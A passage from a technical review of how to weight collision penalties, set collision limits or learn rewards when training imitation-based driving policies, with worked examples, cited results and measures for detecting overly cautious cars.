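Normalising also allowed the researchers to calculate a penalty for falling instead of searching for one. A run ended when the robot's body hit the ground. An unskilled robot earns mostly negative imitation reward, so it could gain by falling early. To prevent this, WASABI gives a fall the reward

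$$\frac{-5}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the total for scoring five standard deviations below average at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is −500. According to the paper, the reward at any one step is above −5 with a probability of more than 99.99%. That holds if the scores follow a bell curve. For an arbitrary distribution, the guarantee is only about 96%, but a whole run at that level is still very unlikely, so falling on purpose doesn't pay.

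The designer still has to choose a weight. WASABI multiplies the imitation reward and the fall penalty by the same factor, then adds the steadying terms. The factor differs from motion to motion, but the ratio between imitation and falling, which matters most for caution, stays fixed. Normalising the reward also makes it average zero however well the robot moves, so it cannot be used to measure how good the imitation is.

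The same normalisation would work badly for a collision penalty because it would increase the penalty for each collision as the car became safer. If collisions happen on 1% of steps, the penalty's standard deviation is about 0.1, and dividing by it multiplies the penalty for each collision by 10. Once training has reduced collisions to one step in 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the multiplier is 100. It is better to count each collision as 1, normalise only the imitation signal, and state the weight in standard deviations of that signal.

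### RAIL's numbers

Bhattacharyya and colleagues set RAIL's weight by trying penalties $R$ from 0 to 5,000 and evaluating the policies with 10,000 rollouts. The best value was 2,000 for the binary penalty and 1,000 for the smooth one.

These numbers do not carry over to other systems. RAIL uses a Wasserstein critic, and the paper does not report the typical size of its scores. If another critic's scores were a hundred times smaller, a penalty of 2,000 would act like 200,000 in RAIL. The simulator's rules also matter, since a car that stays in contact with another for ten steps incurs ten penalties in RAIL but only one in a simulator that ends the run at the first contact. Even within RAIL, with the same data and the same kind of critic, changing the form of the penalty halved the penalty value that worked best.

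The paper also omits the results for the weights it didn't choose, so a reader can't tell whether 4,000 would have done almost as well or brought the traffic to a halt. The range of weights is worth copying because it started at 0 and so included imitation without any penalty.

Copying a weight from a paper is often risky because the details needed to interpret it are missing. Knox and colleagues examined ten publications on reinforcement learning for driving in detail, and only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. Without all four, readers can't work out how large the penalty for a crash is relative to the reward for a trip.

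### What a weight implies about risk

Knox and colleagues offer a calculation that turns a reward function into a tolerated crash rate. It needs the total reward $G$ for a successful trip, for a crash partway and for standing still. The *indifference point* is the success probability $p$ at which driving and standing still are equally good:

$$G_{\text{still}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{G_{\text{still}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

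Suppose a successful trip earns 10, standing still earns 0 and a crash earns −1,000. Then $p = 1000/1010$, or about 0.990, so driving is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 99.0% of the time. A learner that crashes in 5% of trips would average

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 1000 = -40.5$$

by driving and 0 by standing still. Unless it can become more skilful, it does best to stand still.

The formula also gives the largest crash penalty that a learner of a given skill can bear before standing still becomes the better choice:

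| Trips that end in a crash | Largest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40 |
| 5% | 190 |
| 1% | 990 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 |

In adversarial imitation, the three totals must include the critic's reward, which usually lowers the total for standing still because a parked car looks unlike the demonstrator. In WASABI's units with $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose an average run totals 0, a motionless robot totals −100 because it scores one standard deviation below average at every step, and an immediate fall totals −500. The indifference point is then $400/500 = 0.8$, so the robot gains by attempting the motion if it falls less than one time in five.

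Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, which is reasonable for judging finished trips but can understate the learner's caution. Suppose the reward of 10 comes in equal parts over 600 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted value at the start of the trip is only about 1.7. If the only danger is at the first step, such as when pulling out into traffic, the penalty of −1,000 is not discounted, so driving has a positive expected return only if the risk is below 0.17%. A designer who wants to predict what the learner will do should therefore repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training.

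### The real cost of a crash and the unskilled learner

With a penalty of 1,000, a learner that crashes 5% of the time does better by standing still, but the penalty is still very lenient by the standards of real roads. If each trip is 1 km long, driving and standing still score equally at about one crash per 100 km. By Knox and colleagues' figures, the drunk teenage driver covers about 2,000 km per crash. They assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so the sober teenager drives about 75,000 km per crash. The penalty would have to be roughly 750,000 for driving to beat standing still only when a learner crashed less often than the sober teenager, or on fewer than one trip in 75,000.

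Measuring the reward in money gives a similar result. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in a currency, so that the parts can be added without arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 to the passenger, one death offsets the value of 1.16 million trips.

So a weight that reflects the real harm of a crash can be thousands of times too high for training a learner that still drives badly. That weight would be right on a public road, where a car that crashes in 5% of trips should not be driving. In simulation, though, crashes hurt nobody, and a learner that stands still never gets the practice it needs to become safe.

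Knox and colleagues respond by separating the reward that defines the task from the weight used in training. The task reward should reflect how bad each outcome really is, regardless of how good the current policy is. Only the training weight starts small and rises. If the learner still remains stationary once the weight reaches its true value, the designer learns that the policy is not yet good enough, which a lower weight would have hidden. For a policy that simulates human traffic, the target should instead be the human crash rate, which a designer can measure directly.

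### Published rewards mostly err the other way

Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could analyse give a higher score for crashing halfway through a drive than for never moving. One of the seven, from controllable imitative reinforcement learning (CIRL), adds the car's speed in km/h to the score at every step of a tenth of a second, so two steps at 60 km/h add 120, while hitting another vehicle subtracts 100. The reward published with the CARLA simulator adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage.

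The other two rewards score standing still above a guaranteed crash, but they are also lenient. One, for crossing junctions with a restricted view, has an indifference point of 0.835. The other, from a system called LeTS-Drive, subtracts at least 500 for a collision and more at higher speeds. Its indifference point is 0.962, but a trip in its simulator is only 40 metres long, so driving is still worthwhile at about one crash per kilometre. (The appendix gives the total for a crash as −515.71, but the published indifference point follows only if the total is about −2,342, which is what the reward formula gives.) These estimates rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the shortfalls are too large for errors in those assumptions to matter much. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, driving is worthwhile at 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

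The survey does not show that excessive caution is rare in practice, because researchers probably discard rewards that cause it. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. They would have rejected a reward that left the car parked, but could have kept one that was too lenient about crashes, because the car could still drive. The survey also covers mostly pure reinforcement learning, where only the reward makes the car move.

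### Raising the weight in stages

A safer way to find the training weight is to start with an imitator that already drives and add the penalty gradually. The designer first saves a copy of the imitator and measures its collision rate and progress without any penalty. The designer then normalises the imitation signal and chooses a first weight well below the indifference point for the imitator's crash rate. After training until both measures settle, the designer records them, raises the weight (by half, say) and continues from the policy just trained. Repeating the process with a few different random seeds shows whether a change comes from the weight or from chance.

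The designer can use progress to decide when to stop raising the weight. Progress is also easier to estimate than the collision rate, because every run yields a value for progress while only a few contain a crash. The best policy can change abruptly at particular weights, so if progress drops suddenly, the designer should go back to the last good policy and try a smaller increase. If progress falls slowly, the designer needs to have decided in advance how many points of progress to give up for a one-point fall in collisions.

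Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, provide a good example of such a record, although the setting they varied was not a penalty weight. Their driving system proposes a short movement, and a separate network predicts whether it will lead to a crash. If the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the system makes another proposal, taking the rejected ones into account. Lowering the threshold makes the car more cautious. With up to five corrections for each movement, the results in the Waymax simulator were:

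| Threshold | Share of warnings that were right | Share of crashes predicted | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | 2.00% | 94.7% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 1.47% | 77.5% |

Guo and colleagues chose 0.75. Lowering the value from 0.80 to 0.75 reduced progress by about 1.4 points for each point of collisions avoided. Lowering it further to 0.70 reduced progress by about 80 points for each point of collisions avoided, because four out of five warnings were now false and the car kept correcting safe movements.

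Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned by trial and error, as this one is, may suit only the algorithm and scenes used for tuning. They also suspect that designers often train the final agent for longer than the trial agents. If so, a weight chosen using partly trained drivers will probably be lower than the fully trained driver could take without becoming too cautious. Knox and colleagues accept tuning for temporary training rewards, provided the reward that defines the task stays separate. In a staged search, this means setting the acceptable collision rate and loss of progress beforehand, training at full length for the last few weights, and checking the result on scenes not used in the search.

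### Keeping the policy close to the imitator

Starting from a good imitator doesn't stop later training from moving far away from it. A *KL penalty* charges the policy for doing so. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For an imitator $\pi_0$ and the policy $\pi$ in training, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

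The divergence is 0 when the two policies give every action the same probability. Suppose that in some situation the imitator keeps its speed with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1. A new policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.37. One that brakes 99% of the time has a divergence of 3.8, and one that always brakes has an infinite divergence.

The training program subtracts $\lambda$ times this divergence from the reward. For a single decision between the two actions, the best policy depends on how much more reward braking earns than keeping speed, measured in multiples of $\lambda$:

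| Advantage of braking | Best probability of braking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| $1\lambda$ | 32% |
| $10\lambda$ | 91% |
| $100\lambda$ | 99% |

The policy can therefore still brake when braking matters a great deal, but small advantages change its behaviour only a little. The anchor also avoids the problem of the critic's scale, because the unit of the divergence doesn't drift during training. The divergence depends only on the two policies' probabilities, and the imitator stays fixed. The cloning term in BC-SAC has a similar effect, but only in the situations the humans recorded, while a KL penalty can apply wherever the learner drives.

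Guo and colleagues used a KL penalty when they trained CorrectionPlanner. The system first learned by imitation, choosing every half second from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements. It then practised among simulated cars that a second network controlled and that reacted to it. The training program made the movements in well-scoring runs more likely, with a KL penalty towards the imitator. The reward for a run was

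$$\text{progress} \times [\text{no collision}] - [\text{collision}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and progress is relative to the human driver's, up to 1. The researchers included progress to discourage crawling. A full trip earns 1, standing still 0 and a crash −1, so the indifference point is 0.5. By the standard of Knox and colleagues this is extremely lenient, but the imitator already crashed in only 2.3% of runs and was in no danger of parking.

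In Waymax with reactive traffic, the stages of training gave these results:

| Training | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34% | 95.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement, no self-correction | 2.21% | 95.0% |
| Full method, self-correction switched off for the test | 2.20% | 95.0% |
| Full method | 1.68% | 94.2% |

Reinforcement learning alone changed little, as expected with a lenient reward and a KL penalty. Most of the drop in collisions came from the corrections made while driving. Guo and colleagues attribute the lost progress to the car slowing down or yielding at junctions and then speeding up again, and they consider this an acceptable trade-off.

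Under the paper's own reward, a crash loses nearly 1 in progress and incurs a penalty of another 1, so avoiding one percentage point of collisions is worth roughly a little under two points of progress. In Waymax, the full method avoided 0.66 points of collisions and lost 1.54 points of progress, slightly more than that trade justifies. On the nuPlan benchmark, it avoided 0.59 points and lost 0.82, which is a net gain. The tables give no error bars, and the traffic in the tests differed from the traffic in training, so the shortfall in Waymax may be noise. All of these comparisons keep the KL penalty, so they don't show how much caution it prevented.

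A KL penalty may do little to prevent a policy from staying stopped too long, because it compares the two policies' choices in each situation rather than their driving as a whole. Recordings of human driving include many cars waiting at lights or in queues, so an imitator may well predict that a stationary car will stay stationary. The policy is then penalized for stopping but very little for remaining stopped. The designer still needs to reward progress, or at least measure it.

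### One policy for many weights

Training a new policy for every weight takes a lot of compute, so some recent driving systems train a single policy that receives the weights as inputs. At the start of each run, the program draws a random weight for each part of the reward, gives these weights to the policy and uses them to calculate its reward. After training, a designer can change the weights and see how the behaviour changes without retraining the policy.

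Sisask and colleagues trained their Tartu drivers in this way. A collision cost the car

$$C\,(1 + 0.1v),$$

with $v$ the speed in m/s and $C$ the car's random coefficient, at most 1. At 10 m/s and the highest coefficient, a crash cost 2, as much as the reward for reaching eight waypoints. The policy did respond to its inputs. Cars with a coefficient below 0.1 took part in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. If one car in a collision had a low coefficient, the other car's coefficient made little difference, presumably because a careful driver can do only so much about a careless one.

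The collision rate at a given coefficient also depends on the coefficients of the surrounding cars, so a designer using such a policy to choose a weight should vary the input for one car and keep the traffic the same. The penalty can also include more than the coefficient. In this system, a collision ended the car's run only when $C$ was at least 0.5, so at those values a car that collided also lost all its later rewards.

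*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique for a different purpose. Its simulator, Gigapixel, fills each scene with copies of one policy and gives each copy its own random weights for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and other terms. Some copies drive cautiously and others aggressively, which exposes the policy to more varied traffic and makes it more robust. This policy is then used to train a second one that takes only rendered images as input.

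Neither system learns its driving from a critic trained on human recordings. A designer who added the weights as inputs to the policy in adversarial imitation would need to give them to the critic as well. Otherwise the critic would compare the demonstrator with a blend of all the agent's driving styles, and crawling at high weights would affect the imitation reward for normal driving at low weights. The range of weights also has to be wide enough from the start, because no one can reliably predict how a policy trained on weights from 0 to 1 would drive at a weight of 5.

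## Using a collision limit or a learned reward instead of a fixed penalty

A designer may find it easier to say how many collisions are acceptable than to choose a penalty weight. *Constrained reinforcement learning* starts from that number. With $g$ for the imitation gap and $c$ for the crash probability, as in the earlier example, the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\; g(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(\pi) \le d,$$

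where $d$ is the highest crash probability the designer will accept. Training programs usually solve it through the *Lagrangian*,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = g(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The policy minimises this expression, while a separate update adjusts the *multiplier* $\lambda$, which cannot go below 0, to maximise it. After each batch of rollouts, the program measures the crash rate $\hat c$ and sets

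$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat c - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when the car crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often. At any given moment the policy trains just as it would under a fixed penalty weight of $\lambda$, because $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

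This also corrects for the critic's arbitrary scale. If the imitation signal were ten times larger, the multiplier would settle at a value ten times larger and the car would drive the same way.

### The three behaviours under a limit

Suppose the designer of the car behind a slower vehicle sets $d = 0.02$. Normal following crashes in 5% of runs, which is too often, and slow driving crashes in 1%, which is less than the limit allows. The best solution follows normally in 25% of runs and drives slowly in 75%:

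$$0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.01 = 0.02.$$

The average imitation gap is then 0.475, compared with 0.6 for driving slowly every time. The multiplier settles around 12.5, the weight at which the two behaviours score equally. Just below 12.5, the policy follows normally and its crash rate is 0.03 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by $0.03\eta$. Just above 12.5, the policy drives slowly and the multiplier falls by $0.01\eta$. Three falls cancel one rise, which produces the 25:75 split.

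That split exists only as an average over training. The final saved policy either breaks the limit or drives more cautiously than the limit requires. To get the mixture, the designer has to keep both policies and pick one at random for each trip. The car would then drive normally on only one trip in four, which few people would want.

With $d = 0$, only stopping satisfies the limit. Every crash during training also raises the multiplier permanently, because the multiplier falls only when the measured crash rate is below the limit, and that rate can't be below 0. Using a limit spares the designer from guessing a penalty weight, but the designer must still judge how much risk is acceptable, and a limit of zero can stop the car from driving just as surely as a very large penalty.

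One way to avoid choosing $d$ is to take it from the demonstrator. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, add the constraint

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{cost}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\text{cost}]$$

to GAIL. Their program updates the critic, the policy and the multiplier in turn, and the multiplier rises whenever the agent's average cost exceeds the demonstrator's. This suits graded costs, such as time spent close to other cars, because the limit automatically allows as much closeness as the humans accepted.

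For crashes, the demonstrator's rate can be far too strict a limit. If the recordings contain no crashes, $d = 0$. Even a limit of 0.61%, the collision rate of the recorded humans in Waymax, would force the learner in the example to drive slowly in 61% of runs and park in the other 39%, because it lacks the humans' skill and can match their crash rate only by driving less. A designer could start with a limit near the learner's current crash rate and lower it as the learner's driving improves.

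### When the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it can keep rising after it has reached a sensible value. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and $d = 0.02$, and an untrained policy crashes in 20% of runs. The multiplier gains 1.8 per update and reaches 54 after 30 updates, well above the 40 at which stopping becomes the best behaviour. If the car now parks, the multiplier falls by only $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$ per update. It takes 70 updates to fall back to 40 and another 275, with the car driving slowly, to reach 12.5. If training ends during this recovery, the car will be parked or crawling, even though the collision limit doesn't require either.

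Tight limits make recovery slower, since the multiplier can never fall by more than $\eta d$ per update. They also make the crash rate hard to measure. With a limit of 0.1% and batches of 100 runs, a policy exactly at the limit has no crash in nine batches out of ten. Each of those batches lowers the multiplier by $0.001\eta$, while a batch with one crash raises it by $0.009\eta$. Starting with a competent imitator and a sensible multiplier also helps. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that the method is sensitive to the multiplier's initial value.

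*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats adjusting the multiplier as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update corresponds to integral control, which responds to accumulated error. The paper adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess of crashes and disappears with it, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the crash rate is changing. Together these two terms damp the swings. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this version and an ordinary multiplier on its own tasks, even after much tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

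Capping the multiplier is a simpler guard against excessive caution. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed multipliers of 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 1,000. It set the cap at the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the reward it earned with no multiplier. A driving designer could apply the same rule to progress. If slow driving covers half the distance of normal following, the cap in the example would be 10. The car would then keep following normally and crash in 5% of runs, over the limit of 2%. The designer would learn that this learner cannot meet the limit without losing too much progress, which is more useful than getting a car that meets the limit by staying parked.

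### Tests on driving tasks

Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, used multipliers to train small robot cars to keep to their lane in the Duckietown simulator. The reward was distance travelled. The limits were an average deviation of 0.5 decimetres from the lane centre and 0.02 collisions per run. For comparison, they trained the same learning algorithm, PPO, on a reward with fixed weights.

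| Method | Lane deviation (dm) | Collisions per run | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, discrete actions | 0.66 | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| Fixed weights, discrete actions | 0.99 | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Multipliers, continuous actions | 0.31 | 0.05 | 62.4 |
| Fixed weights, continuous actions | 1.04 | 0.34 | 51.3 |

The multipliers reduced collisions and increased distance, so these cars did not become safer by driving less. They still collided far more often than the limit allowed, more than eight times as often with discrete actions. Tightening the lane limit from 0.75 to 0.5 made the car steer more and cover less distance. The multiplier update printed by Gao and colleagues has a minus sign where their Lagrangian requires a plus, which would lower the penalty after too many collisions. This is probably a misprint, since the tighter limit did reduce deviation. The results average only two training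 seeds, and the distances with continuous actions vary widely.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained cars on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. They limited a risk score that combines the probability of a collision with the harm it would do to everyone involved, and kept ordinary collision penalties in the reward. At a limit of 1.0, only their full system, which had a memory of past observations and trained more often on rare, high-risk moments, converged within the limit. Without that extra training, the car learned little from the risk score because it was near zero at most steps.

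In 75 test scenes, the full system's average risk to other road users fell from 0.099 to 0.088 and then 0.071 as the limit tightened from 1.0 to 0.75 and 0.6. These differences are small compared with the variation in the data. A driver with no risk term scored 0.398, and one with the risk score as a fixed penalty scored 0.158. At the tightest limit, a constrained version without the memory scored 0.213, worse than the fixed penalty, so a multiplier alone was not enough.

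Li and Okhrin's evaluation covers risk, comfort and time to collision but not progress. In one scene, their car stayed behind a cyclist throughout while the other versions tried to overtake. Waiting was reasonable because the oncoming lane was congested, but without a measure of progress, the evaluation can't show whether the car also waits when the road is clear. All the versions ended training with similar rewards, which include speed and progress, so extreme caution seems unlikely.

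Limits can also conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gave a toy car one limit on acceleration and another that required braking for pedestrians. The expert controller hit pedestrians in 18% of tests. An imitator with only the acceleration limit hit them in 31%, because it could not brake hard enough. An imitator that treated both limits as equally important hit them in 14%, and one that ranked pedestrian safety above acceleration hit them in 0%. RAIL penalises both collisions and hard braking, so a designer who replaces those penalties with limits has to decide which limit the car may break in an emergency when it cannot meet both.

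*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) builds the limit into each policy update instead of adjusting a multiplier alongside it. On the simulated robots of the *GUARD* (2023) benchmark, methods like this kept rewards high but compromised safety on complex tasks. Methods that adjust a multiplier were the safest overall but struggled to learn the task with robot arms.

### Limits that apply in each situation

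A limit on the average crash rate does not control how the crashes are distributed. In one *Saute RL* task, a simulated car trained with an ordinary multiplier had an average safety cost of 16.7 per run, but the worst 1% of runs had costs of 64 or more. A car could meet an average collision limit by driving very slowly on easy roads and still crash at one difficult junction.

Some methods therefore learn a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state with a second neural network. This could confine caution to where it is needed. But *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the network may generalise a high penalty from a hazard to safe states nearby, and that the multipliers oscillate even more than a single multiplier does. The paper proposes a more stable way to train the network.

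Another approach corrects individual actions. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, tested it on simulated racing. For each state $x$, a model of the car supplies a set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ of actions from which the car can stay safe. Training alternates one ordinary behaviour-cloning step with a block of safety steps. Each safety step moves the network's action $u$ towards its *projection*, the nearest safe action:

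$$\Pi_{\mathcal{C}(x)}(u) = \arg\min_{u' \in \mathcal{C}(x)} \lVert u' - u \rVert^2.$$

The safety step projects actions onto the set of safe actions, so it doesn't change an action that is already safe. Once an action is safe, the loss doesn't push the policy to slow down further, whereas a graded collision warning often does.

With a large enough weight on the safety steps, the trained driver violated its constraints in 1% of runs, compared with 15% for imitation alone, and it lapped just as fast. The best weighted penalty left about six times as many violations. Cao and Borrelli prove that their procedure approaches the best safe imitation under certain conditions, but they report that racing does not meet those conditions and that the gain there came from the data collected during training. The result is good evidence that a driver can be made safer without losing speed when the designer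 can compute which actions are safe. Computing this is much harder in traffic, where safety depends on what other drivers do.

### Limiting the loss of imitation instead

A designer mainly worried about excessive caution can reverse the problem and minimise crashes subject to a limit on the imitation gap. With a limit of 0.35, the car in the example would follow normally in half the runs and drive slowly in the other half, with a crash probability of 0.03. It could not park in every run, because a parked car has a gap of 1.0.

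The multiplier now weights imitation, so it works like a KL penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a learned multiplier this way. Early in training, the policy differed greatly from the human-guided behaviour, so the multiplier rose above 1 and imitation dominated. As the policy came closer, the multiplier fell to about 0.3 and the reward had more influence. For the collision problem, this arrangement guarantees that the policy stays reasonably close to the demonstrator, but it doesn't guarantee any particular crash rate.

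### Inferring the trade-off from people's choices

The designer can also learn the reward from data about what people prefer, instead of choosing a weight or a limit. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal. This function is usually a weighted sum of features such as speed, distance to other cars and collisions. A learner then trains on that reward. Shao and colleagues mention two drawbacks: the method often takes a lot of computation, and several reward functions may explain the same behaviour.

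The ambiguity is severe for collisions. If a driver waits behind a van rather than take a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash to save 10 seconds, the driver must consider a crash worse than losing 10,000 seconds. If the same driver accepts a one-in-a-million risk for the same saving, a crash must be less bad than losing 10 million seconds. Every weight between those limits explains both choices, and the limits themselves assume that the driver judged the risks correctly. Even the driver's exact weight could be too high for training a clumsy learner.

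People can also compare runs, including crashes and long waits that no demonstrator would produce. The usual *Bradley–Terry model* describes each run by its feature totals $\Phi$ and predicts that a person will prefer run 1 to run 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top\Phi_1 - w^\top\Phi_2)}},$$

where $w$ holds the reward weights. If run 1 scores two points higher, the predicted probability is 88%. Training adjusts $w$ to fit the answers. A designer can use this to ask directly about caution, for example whether people prefer a car that waits a minute behind a van or one that passes it with 30 centimetres to spare.

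Collecting such runs normally means training policies and letting them drive, often repeatedly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, published in September 2026, avoid this with a method called EARS. It has two stages:

- Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task. They agree on a small set of measurable features, write each as a Python function and estimate its range.
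- The program invents runs by drawing random feature totals from those ranges. It asks for a preference between two invented runs that differ in at most two features, and fits the weights to the answers.

The program chooses each question to be informative. If the answers contain no noise, each one rules out all the weights that would give the pair the opposite ranking. The program then asks about the pair whose ranking varies most across the remaining weights.

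Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs matched a known reward's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In nearly every case where a language model answered the questions from a realistic written description, EARS scored higher than asking the model to write the reward directly. In the insulin task that prioritised health, for example, EARS scored 0.85 and the directly written reward scored 0.27.

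The exception was the highway reward that balances speed against safe distances, which is the trade-off behind excessive caution. EARS scored about 0 on it, against 0.27 for direct prompting. With an extremely detailed description, EARS scored 0.20 and direct prompting 0.17. For a reward based on speed alone, both methods scored at least 0.94. Answers calculated from the known reward worked much better than direct prompting on the speed-and-distance reward too, which suggests that the language model's answers were the problem.

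No people answered the comparisons, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train a policy on any reward that EARS produced. The 500 test runs came from policies trained on the known reward, so a learned reward could rank them well and still give a high score to behaviour missing from them, such as parking. Matching the known highway reward would not guarantee safe driving, because that reward gives 0 for a step with a collision and can give less than 0 for a step without one if cars follow too closely or accelerate hard.

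### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design uses the designer's reward but doesn't take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The reward is therefore evidence of what they want in those situations, but little evidence of what they want elsewhere.

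The algorithm first works out how an agent would behave in the training environment under the written weights $\tilde w$, and records the average features $\tilde\phi$ of that behaviour. It then assigns each candidate $w$ for the true weights a probability

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

The numerator is large if the behaviour would score well under $w$. $\beta$ expresses how competent the designer is, and $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written reward. $Z(w)$ corrects for weights under which any written reward would have scored well. Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers approximate it. One approximation treats the behaviour as if it were $\beta$ human demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning. The agent then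 samples plausible weights and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case score across the sample.

The test used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target over dirt and grass on maps without lava, but the test maps contained 5% lava. An agent that took the reward literally could walk straight through the lava. The inverse-design agent avoided it because any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, and some of the plausible weights were strongly negative. It also avoided lava when given raw observations instead of terrain labels, though less successfully when the designer had based the reward on a terrain classifier.

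Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that the agent would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The same problem can make a driver too cautious. Suppose the designer of the three-behaviour car wrote a penalty weight of 5 and saw normal following. Any weight below 12.5 would have produced the same driving, so the written weight is evidence of little more than that the true one is below about 12.5. If the car then enters busier traffic, where following crashes in 10% of runs and slow driving in 2%, following still has the lower loss at the written weight, 0.6 against 0.7. At a weight of 12.5, the loss is 1.35 for following, 0.85 for slow driving and 1.0 for stopping, so a worst-case planner slows down.

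Such a planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which plan has the best worst case. If the starting state counts as zero under every plausible reward, the agent tries to stay there when the estimates vary widely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that using the average features from training worked better. For an imitation learner, the demonstrator's average features would be a natural choice, since the car would then fall back on familiar driving instead of standing still. The researchers also expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential, which would let the agent learn that some unfamiliar things are harmless.

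### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the designer supplies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A weight matched to the imitation signal | The car parks if the weight is too high for its skill |
| Limit on collisions | An acceptable crash rate and many rollouts | The multiplier overshoots, or only driving less can meet the limit |
| Limit on the imitation gap | An acceptable departure from the demonstrator | Crashes may remain too frequent |
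| Projection onto safe actions | A model that identifies safe actions | The model is wrong or unavailable in mixed traffic |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations and suitable features | Many crash weights explain the same driving |
| Comparisons between runs | Features and reliable answers | Poor answers about speed and distance give a poor reward |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward and the situations it was meant for | Worst-case planning avoids whatever is unfamiliar |

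For a designer who already has a competent imitator and a simulator, a collision limit is the most practical replacement for a fixed weight. The limit should start near the imitator's own crash rate, and the multiplier should have a cap based on lost progress. Learned rewards are less ready, but comparisons can still help the designer choose the limit by showing how much delay people would accept for fewer crashes.

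## Testing a trained policy for excessive caution

A low collision rate does not show that a penalty, a limit or a learned reward has worked, because a car that never moves may have the lowest rate of all. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) warns that static policies can artificially reduce the collision rate to zero. Some benchmarks guarantee this by the way they count collisions. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, which counts only *at-fault* collisions, those for which the tested car could be responsible. It excludes rear-end collisions and any collision in which someone else hits the car while it is stopped, so a car that never moves has a collision rate of zero.

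### Measures that reveal caution

Several other measures can show the fault, though each has a blind spot.

| Measure | Sign of excessive caution | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Route progress, relative to the human's | Well below 100% | In short runs that start at the human's speed, the car covers ground while braking |
| Distribution of speeds | Too much time at low speeds | An average can hide a car that alternates between stopping and speeding |
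| Time gap to the car ahead | Longer than the human's | It has no value for a stopped car |
| Hard braking per kilometre | High, if the car brakes for harmless objects | A crawling car never needs to brake hard |
| Time stopped while the human was moving | More than a few per cent | Yielding once can leave the car behind a red light that the human passed |
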